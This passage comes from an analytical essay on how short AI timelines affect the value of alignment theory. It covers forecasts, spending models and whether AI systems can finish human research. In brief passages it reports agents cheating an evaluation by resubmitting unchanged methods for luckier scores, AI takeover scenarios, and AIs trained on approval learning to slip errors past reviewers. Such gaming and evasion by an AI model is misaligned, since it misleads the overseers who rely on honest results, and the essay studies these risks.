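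Wu assumes that the solver recognises success immediately, but theorists may not. They can check a proof, but they must judge whether a definition captures real agents, so a correct theory could go unused for years. Wu also finds that a researcher who bears the cost of developing new approaches but receives only part of the reward for success will try fewer of them than a funder would like, which is relevant to the worry about shared assumptions. Grants that reward new lines of attack could therefore increase M more than grants that add people to existing ones.

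### Recent results in agent theory

Theorists are still producing results. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to recover that model from the agent's choices. The theorem applies only to environments the agent can observe completely, which excludes most real-world environments.

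Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are part of their own environment. Their *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and proves that a version of it fails in ways researchers had long asserted informally. The proof is useful, but it also shows how early the work is, since theorists were still establishing exactly what was wrong with the standard model.

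Results like these are weak evidence of how much work remains. Cotton-Barratt warns that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, in which case progress on the others barely helps. The few theoretical papers published each year are consistent with almost any value of D above the effort already spent. AI systems have become much better at proving precisely stated conjectures, but Inc. Russia reports that checking and interpreting the output is becoming the new obstacle.

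### How long theorists have

Forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The shortest detailed timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The project's first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

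By August the group's forecasts were slightly shorter still. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Halstead was more cautious and gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group also forecasts a later milestone closer to transformative AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would lengthen the timelines. Halstead allows for serial time in AI development too, by setting a minimum of six months between the two milestones in a quarter of his simulations to cover unknown bottlenecks.

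Several forecasts from October 2026 onwards give shorter timelines. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" on 8 October. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report didn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), so nobody can score the prediction properly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months at the current pace.

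LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is at the slow end of the forecasts. In its April and May 2026 survey, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. According to Lee, the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

Recent evidence favours forecasters who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders had been a little too optimistic. But these were short-term forecasts, and benchmarks may exaggerate progress in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that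 the length of real research tasks its systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend implied. Short timelines are still reasonable given this evidence, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about the next three years.

Halstead's figures can serve as a rough timeline if the Automated Coder stands in for transformative AI. They give a 60% chance of arrival in about three years and a 20% chance of arrival in about eight. If the remaining 20% falls at 25 years, M averages 13% when it depends on effort alone, but only 6% if theory also needs more than eight years. With arrival fixed at 2050, M would be about 28% on effort alone. Moving from a fixed 2050 date to Halstead's timeline therefore cuts M by slightly more than half, and adding the minimum of more than eight years cuts it by slightly more than half again.

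## Do short timelines make an extra year of theory worth less?

Short timelines make theorists less likely to finish in time, but they don't necessarily make an extra researcher-year less valuable. If transformative AI arrives in three years, theorists will have done fairly little work by then, so one more researcher-year is a larger fraction of the total. If returns are logarithmic, that researcher-year therefore raises M by more than it would if AI took 25 years to arrive.

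### The extra year in the running example

If theorists complete z researcher-years before transformative AI arrives, one more adds approximately

ΔM = 1 / (z × ln(100,000/300)) = 1 / (5.81z)

The table applies this to the three arrival dates, with A and U as before.

| Arrival in | Total researcher-years | Gain in M | A × U | Gain in M × A × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 450 | 0.00038 | 0.03 | 0.000011 |
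| 10 years | 800 | 0.00022 | 0.10 | 0.000022 |
| 25 years | 1,550 | 0.00011 | 0.21 | 0.000023 |

The extra year adds more than three times as much to M in the three-year case as in the 25-year case. Multiplying by A and U reverses the order, because both are much lower in the three-year case. The resulting gain in the three-year case is about half as large as in either of the other cases.

Short timelines make an extra year of theory worth less here, but they reduce its value by a much smaller proportion than the programme's total chance of success. With the first set of weights (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3), an extra researcher-year adds on average 19 in a million to the chance that theory matures, fits and gets used. With the short-timeline weights (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), it adds 15 in a million, which is 23% less. The programme's total chance of success falls by 57%, from 0.025 to 0.011. Based on M alone,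 the extra year would seem to be worth over a third more under short timelines.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made the general argument for early scenarios at a time when most people in the field expected AI to take decades. He compared extra safety work aimed at AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with extra work aimed at AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years away. His direct-value model assumes that work done today doesn't change how much other people do. The value of soon-focused work relative to later-focused work is then

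v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario. The term n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing what will be useful for a distant problem. The term r is all the relevant work that people will do on the problem before they need the solution. The formula uses 1/r because returns are logarithmic.

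His growth model goes to the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. If an extra researcher makes the field 1% larger today, it stays 1% larger than it would have been until AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase has the same value whether the total is 500 researcher-years or 5,000, so the arrival date stops mattering. What counts is how much a unit of work enlarges the field now, which depends on the work people have already done, h:

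v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
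| Work already done, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

In the direct-value model, the medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at later AI, even though the researchers typically thought early AI less than a quarter as likely. In the growth model, they give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

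Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might change a definite preference for soon-focused work into a definite preference for the opposite. He also noted that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other.

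Of the four ratios, the probability ratio has probably changed most since 2015. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the 50 after that would use 1 instead of 0.22. If the other medians stayed the same, the models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour early scenarios.

Cotton-Barratt was comparing two problems that a researcher might choose between, so his ratios don't measure the value of theory as a whole. A proof about agents could help whenever AI arrives, so its value is a sum over all the possible arrival dates. The ratios are more useful for choosing a topic within theory, for example between a quick result about systems that resemble today's and a general account of agency.

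### Growth and serial time

Cotton-Barratt's growth model changes the result of the running example. Theorists have done 300 researcher-years of work so far, so one more increases the total by 1/300. If that proportional increase lasts until arrival, it adds 0.00057 to M whatever the arrival date. The three-year case then loses its advantage in M, and once M is multiplied by A and U, the extra year is worth seven times as much in the 25-year case as in the three-year case.

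An extra researcher-year is also worth more at later dates because some research has to be done in sequence. If the theory needs at least eight more years, it can't be finished in the three-year case. The next table gives the average gain in M × A × U from an extra researcher-year under each assumption, in chances per million.

| Assumption | First weights | Short-timeline weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
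| Effort alone | 19 | 15 | −23% |
| Uncertain serial minimum (0, 8 or 20 years) | 14 | 8 | −43% |
| Lasting growth of the field | 64 | 36 | −45% |
| Serial minimum of 8 years | 16 | 7 | −57% |

An extra year of theory is worth less on short timelines in every row of the table. With an eight-year minimum, it loses the same proportion of its value as the whole programme does, to the nearest percentage point, so distinguishing between total and marginal value no longer helps the theorist.

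The growth row seems too optimistic for theory. If the field had grown in proportion to its past work, it should by now have many more than the few dozen people who seem to work in it, and MIRI's technical team closed in 2024 after two decades of such work. An individual theorist may recruit others, but there is little reason to expect this to keep the whole field proportionally larger for 25 years.

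It is harder to judge how much serial time theory needs. In a 2014 essay on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord gave serial time as a reason to begin deep research early. But he was less certain of this effect than of any other he described, and he noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. Conceptual research probably takes longer than a business project, as Darwin's and Einstein's work did, but if two years were enough, the "effort alone" row would be nearly right.

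Ord's main conclusion was that most direct research should wait. He thought it quite plausible that, because people are nearsighted, a given piece of research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. It might address the wrong risk, or somebody else might have done it anyway. Recruiting people or correcting the field's direction, by contrast, could be worth ten times as much early on. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended this broader work for "the next decade", which has now passed. In a note, he credited Cotton-Barratt with a major reason for doing some direct work early, which is to hedge against AI arriving sooner than expected.

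Theory work loses much of its value if it is postponed and timelines are short. A researcher-year of theory done five years from now comes too late for the three-year case, just as work with an eight-year serial minimum does, so the last row of the table applies to it too. Postponing the work lowers its value from 19 to 16 in a million with the first weights, and from 15 to 7 in a million with the short-timeline weights. Training a student who will start producing theory in 2031 is therefore much less attractive to a funder with short timelines than paying someone who can start now.

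### The debate over leverage

Cotton-Barratt's comparison came up again as a dispute about leverage, the expected effect of a unit of effort if a particular timeline comes true. Many people in AI safety believe that short timelines have the most leverage, because few others will have time to help and the danger is greater. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

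MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They estimate the value of that future by multiplying the chances that humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, empowers people with good enough values, and then reasons and cooperates well enough to act on those values. Taylor gets 0.21 for a 2027 timeline, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill gets 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's estimates are three to five times MacAskill's, but both put the value about 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. The 2027 estimates are lower mainly because of a greater risk that a handful of people seize power, and the 2045 estimates mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

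The calculation is rough. Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the table. More seriously, Forethought itself says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The point of the exercise is to include the value of the future in the product, whatever its exact size.

When that value is added to the running example, an extra researcher-year is worth most at the middle date. If the three dates stand for arrival in three, ten and 25 years, and the value of the future in the three-year case counts as 1, the extra year is worth 11 millionths in the three-year case, 28 to 33 millionths in the ten-year case, and 17 to 23 millionths in the 25-year case. The ranges reflect differences between the available estimates.

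MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that people who already know the field and can start direct work immediately should focus on short timelines, if they can reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more there than on medium timelines. They advise funders to focus instead on timelines closer to 2035, because a field short of talent can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

The condition is hard for theory to meet, even though an experienced theorist might seem to be the kind of researcher they have in mind. Leaving aside the value of the future, an extra year of theory is only about half as likely to lead to a usable theory in the three-year case as in the ten-year case. To make up for that and for the better future in 2035, the counterfactual gain G would have to be 2.4 to 2.9 times as large on the short timeline. G may well be larger there, since a rushed transition leaves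 more risk to remove, but a factor of nearly three is a lot to expect. Someone who can also run experiments on existing models would probably meet the condition more easily.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, collects reasons on both sides. Four favour acting on shorter timelines:

- **Neglectedness:** fewer people will get the chance to help, so each contributes more.
- **Predictability:** it is easier to foresee how developers will build AI if they do it soon.
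- **Firefighting:** if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of its probability may lie in unusually fast scenarios.
- **Option value:** people who prepare for short timelines can change plans if AI takes longer, but the reverse is harder.

Five favour longer ones:

- **Career capital:** many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later.
- **Serial dependencies:** some work succeeds only after a long sequence of steps.
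- **Political tractability:** a later US administration may be more willing to regulate.
- **Playing to your outs:** if catastrophe is very likely, the scenarios in which humanity survives may mostly be slow ones.
- **Flourishing futures:** the best outcomes may need more time to prepare.

Delaney finds the reasons for prioritizing shorter timelines somewhat stronger and tentatively suggests acting as if AI will arrive around the 30th percentile of one's timeline. The balance looks different for theory. The running example already includes neglectedness, which triples the gain in M but still doesn't make up for the short timeline in the three-year case. Predictability helps experimenters more than theorists, because theorists look for results that don't depend on how developers build a system. Delaney's own exception for plans that need serial time weakens the option value argument, because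 nobody can rush those plans at the end. Serial dependencies are a strong reason against prioritizing short timelines, while the political argument has little to do with proofs.

Trevor Levin (2026), writing in the newsletter *Multiplier*, puts much more weight on the near future. He starts with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. He then counts effort as three times as effective before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as effective after 2036. This changes the shares to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

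Levin's example is a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree is clearly worthwhile. With them, the student gives up 44% of the weighted total and gains only about 17% (a 40% boost to the 43% that falls between 2029 and 2036), so the degree is not worthwhile. The same reasoning would apply to two years spent learning the mathematics behind logical induction.

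The result depends almost entirely on the multipliers, which imply that effort is nine times as effective before 2029 as after 2036. Levin took them from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey and says they may be totally wrong. In the running example, the ratio between arrival in three years and in 25 is 3.4 for M alone and about 0.5 after multiplying by A and U. A theorist who used Levin's multipliers would be assuming that short timelines make theory more valuable, which they probably don't. Levin adds that research aimed at long timelines is at a disadvantage because it is less neglected and because researchers must guess what AI development will look like by then.

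### Planning over a broad range

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) argues that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years after the time of writing. A plan built around the median would ignore most of that range.

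Ord uses a book to show how much value a project loses when its benefits come late. Planning, writing and publishing a book, then waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years. He gives transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. He includes foundational research among the projects that can bring large benefits after a delay. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after they allow for AI timelines.

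That reassurance depends on a distribution like Ord's. If theory needs at least eight more years, the chance that AI takes longer than that is between 50% and 80% on his timeline, so theory keeps most of its opportunities to matter. On the rough timeline based on Halstead's figures, the chance is about 20%. Both timelines are broad, but someone with the second should discount the work two and a half to four times as heavily as someone with Ord's.

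Ord wants governments and academics to hedge much more against early AI, and he grants that the current neglect of AI safety can make direct work now more valuable than a project that matures later. His complaint is about how the people already working on the problem divide their effort. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that this group neglected early scenarios, partly because few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. By 2026 Ord thought the group was already hedging strongly against early AI and might even be betting on it.

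*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that July, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact as a mistake. A theorist who leaves the field mainly to avoid feeling foolish if AI arrives in 2028 would be making that mistake, but one who leaves because experiments would reduce the risk more would not.

### How sensitive is spending to timelines?

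A funder can respond to timelines by changing how fast to spend as well as what to spend on. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and earns a return on whatever is left. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success over the whole timeline.

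The best spending schedule depends strongly on the median arrival date for AI. If safety is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of the endowment a year in the 2020s with a median of 2030, but only 5% to 7% with a median of 2050. If safety is easy, the rates are closer together, at about 25% and 15% respectively. The community was spending at most 3% at the time. When AI was expected soon, saving money in case it arrived later was rarely the best policy. It made sense mainly when success was out of reach in the near term but steep gains were achievable within a few decades.

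These percentages are only as reliable as the roughly 40 inputs behind them, and Cook says he thought about some of his guesses for just five minutes. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. In both models, the best rate is higher when timelines are short, but their highest rates differ by a factor of seven, so a funder has little guidance on how much faster to spend. Cook and Corlouer also found that spending should be higher when research is either highly serial or highly parallel, but they left the explanation to later work.

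Cook later used the model to estimate how much a funder gains from refining their timelines. He mixed a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from certainty in one to certainty in the other could raise their estimated chance of success by 20% or 35%, depending on the direction, by changing their spending schedule to match. But moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either timeline made very little difference, because a funder near the middle is already preparing for both.

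In the running example, too, moving ten percentage points of probability from the ten-year case to the three-year case lowers the value of an extra researcher-year by only about 5% when effort alone determines M. Small changes matter more for people who are nearly certain that AI is close. If someone gives 90% to the three-year case and divides the rest between the other two, becoming completely certain of the three-year case would lower the value by 9%, or to zero if there is an eight-year serial minimum.

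## Can AI systems finish what human theorists begin?

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that AI systems could take over research that humans leave unfinished. So even if theory needs another eight years and transformative AI is three years away, an extra researcher-year of theory could still be valuable. Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to choose what they work on, and people can hand over only the research agendas they can describe. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

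On this view, it can be reasonable to work on theory that humans alone would need decades to make practical. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI systems to continue it, so partial progress is useful even if it comes only months before AI takes over. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since work on looking inside trained networks or controlling them may become useful sooner. His argument doesn't depend on the possibility that AI will arrive later than expected, which is the usual reason for continuing with theory when timelines are short.

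### A second route to maturity

The maturity factor M can include this route as a second term:

M = h + (1 − h) × a

Here h is the probability that human theorists finish the theory themselves, and a is the probability that, if they don't, AI researchers finish it thanks to the human groundwork. The second probability is a product of its own:

a = P(in time) × P(checked) × P(directed) × P(groundwork decisive)

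AI systems able to finish the theory must exist long enough before transformative AI. People must be able to check the systems' work, someone must assign them to this agenda, and the human groundwork must make the difference between success and failure. Each condition's probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The last condition is included because AI systems good enough to finish the theory might also have developed it from scratch, in which case the human theorists would deserve no credit for it.

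Suppose the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for every arrival date. These numbers are invented, and they make a equal to 1.2%. If human theorists need at least eight more years, M rises from zero to 1.2% in the three-year case and from 17% to 18% in the ten-year case. For someone certain of the three-year case, all of theory's direct value would come from AI systems finishing the work. With the short-timeline weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and with A and U unchanged, the AI route adds only about 7% to the total. But if all four probabilities were 0.7, a would be 24%, and the total would more than double.

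The chance that AI systems able to do research arrive in time depends mainly on the gap between the first capable ones and transformative AI. That gap could be short no matter when transformative AI arrives. The chance also depends on serial time, the time taken by steps that must be done in order. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested that AI might increase the amount of research done in parallel faster than it speeds up each step. That would help less with the search for definitions, which is largely serial.

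### Mathematics that computers can check

Some of the best evidence on AI systems' research abilities comes from mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems with known answers. An audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version's 43 Tier 4 problems, the hardest in the benchmark, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

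Unsolved problems are harder for AI systems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test using 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from the 652 open problems in his catalogue because he thought them both difficult and important. Each AI model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, for more than $220,000 of computing. That is about $44,000 per solution, less than a third of the $150,000 assumed earlier for a researcher-year.

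In October 2026 OpenAI published results on a much larger scale. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. OpenAI had expanded these tests because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so the ratio of 372 families to 4,000 problems only loosely suggests a success rate of about 9%.

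Nobody yet knows how many of the manuscripts are correct. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they are only the manuscripts in which people found problems quickly.

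Theory has an advantage over other alignment research here because Lean can check its formal proofs. Some readers of Nesov's post objected that an AI capable of doing the research might itself be misaligned and therefore untrustworthy. That matters less for a formal proof, because nobody has to trust its author. Epoch AI uses a proof checker designed to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat. But formal proofs can be enormous. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that was not yet in the Lean library.

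A correct proof can also be hard to learn from. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee in The Conversation, in which a senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the results and called publication a first step towards human understanding. Theorists would need that understanding to decide whether a theorem about agents applies to a real system.

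### Who would direct the AI researchers?

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if the leaders of AI companies choose it or defer to agents that choose it. He argued that theorists should therefore concentrate on making their work credible and agreeing on how it would reduce the risk. If they fail, the agents will probably never take up the agenda and the groundwork will be wasted. He also advised theorists to build credentials and good relations with the companies, which may for a time want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. This would be difficult for the theorists, because there are only a few dozen of them and they disagree about what their theory has to deliver.

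John Wentworth, a theorist, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company had a large lead and that the best models didn't stay private for long. As long as one leading company sold access, outsiders could use AI systems to research whatever they liked, so he thought theorists should learn to use those systems well instead of lobbying company leaders. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once they could automate research. He added that speeding up alignment research doesn't help if the arrival of dangerous AI speeds up even more.

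The 2026 results support Wentworth's view of computing costs, at least for mathematics. The most expensive successful attempt on an Erdős problem cost $1,384. A hundred attempts at that price would cost less than a theorist's annual salary. The failed attempts would be a larger expense, but computing power would become the main obstacle to proving theorems about agents only if companies rationed access very severely.

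Access to the best models is a bigger problem. Thane Ruthenis suggested in the same discussion that companies might stop selling their best models once they became too useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress sped up, he thought, a 90-day lag could mean a gap as large as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI's manuscripts came from a model that outsiders could not use, and the company gave no date for its release. The effect is visible in the Erdős problems. Astra had solved five of the 68 by September, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. This is only a rough measure of the gap between the models, because OpenAI did not work under Epoch's limits and Epoch had tested Astra before its release.

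Theorists outside the AI companies can therefore probably direct capable AI researchers, but weaker ones than the companies have. The lag would hurt most on short timelines, because the strongest models determine how much time is left, and outside theorists would be working with older ones.

### Does human groundwork help?

No published experiment has given AI agents an unfinished theory of agency and compared them with agents that start without one. The nearest is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which gave AI agents the more practical job of reducing ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes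 of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on several safety benchmarks and rejected any method that made the model significantly less capable.

The agents' top-ranked methods improved all ten behaviours, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the humans could not. The winning AI score was also the highest of roughly 150, so it was partly luck. In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

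Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as their starting direction and 30 times without one, and both groups did about equally well. This seems to count against Nesov's argument, since an unfinished agenda is also a starting direction, but agents in both groups had read a survey of the existing literature, most of which humans presumably wrote. Agents working on sycophancy closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% without it, though this comparison is only suggestive because it uses a single run of each kind.

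The literature strongly influenced what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach human researchers published in 2023, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. A body of published work can evidently set the direction of research by AI systems even when an individual suggestion changes little, which is roughly what Nesov's argument requires. This also supports his critic Charbel-Raphaël, who warned that if today's agent foundations research is flawed, handing it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps on research methods or on how to verify results.

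In the experiment, the benchmarks limited this danger. For example, the agents switched to another training method when it scored better on jailbreaks. Theorists have no comparable score that would lead an AI researcher to abandon a popular but mistaken definition. Suppose the groundwork has a 20% chance of being decisive, as before, but also a 10% chance of misleading AI researchers who would otherwise have succeeded. That risk would halve the net benefit of the AI route.

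A more capable AI researcher may also need less help. Assuming a system that can finish almost any theory raises P(in time) but should lower P(groundwork decisive), because such a system could probably reconstruct the human work within hours. The groundwork matters most while AI researchers can continue it but still need it, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by "probably a factor of 10", even if AI researchers continue it. He didn't derive the number, but the running example gives a range that includes it. With the invented value of 1.2% for a, the product M × A × U is about seven times as large in the ten-year case as in the three-year case if only total effort matters, and about 50 times as large if humans need at least eight more years. In the latter case, AI researchers keep the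 value above zero but don't make up for most of the loss. The gap would be smaller if developers were more willing to use a theory that their own AI systems had helped to finish.

### From stated problems to the right definitions

The AI systems worked on problems that mathematicians had already stated, but much of the remaining work in alignment theory is finding out what to prove. Epoch AI used AI to translate into Lean the 18 Erdős conjectures that nobody had yet written in it, and Bloom could check each translation because the original problem already had an exact meaning. A formal definition of "agent" can't be checked this way because there is no exact original to compare it with.

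Logical induction, the market-based account of uncertainty about mathematics, involved both kinds of work. Researchers could already list properties that a good reasoner's probabilities should have. Garrabrant and colleagues found a single criterion that implies many of those properties and proved that an algorithm could meet it. An AI system that solves Erdős problems might well have managed the proofs once it had the criterion, but none of the 2026 results shows a system finding a criterion like that.

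One reason for optimism is that hard proofs often require new concepts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the unit-distance result has already inspired further work. But a concept invented for a proof can be clearly tested by whether the proof works, whereas a definition of agency can support valid proofs without describing anything that developers build.

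*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The dangerous cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on human approval then teaches it to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. The paper counts choosing which research directions deserve resources among these tasks, and choosing a definition seems to belong there too. Monitoring works better when the rules are clear. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. But a reviewer who suspects that an AI chose a definition for convenience has no clear rule or score to check it against.

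The most direct evidence about research judgement comes from machine learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to AI models and additional money for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

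The agents completed all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the faults, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

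This is a sample of two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and the grades were too low for mild bias to explain. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

The failures suggest that useful groundwork in theory would help agents judge whether a failed test should end a line of research or shows only that the test was weak. The agents did not need a list of promising ideas, since they found similar ones themselves. A research agenda would supply some of the judgement they lacked if, besides listing open problems, it recorded why earlier definitions failed, which examples a new one must handle, and why theorists still believe in an approach after a disappointing result.

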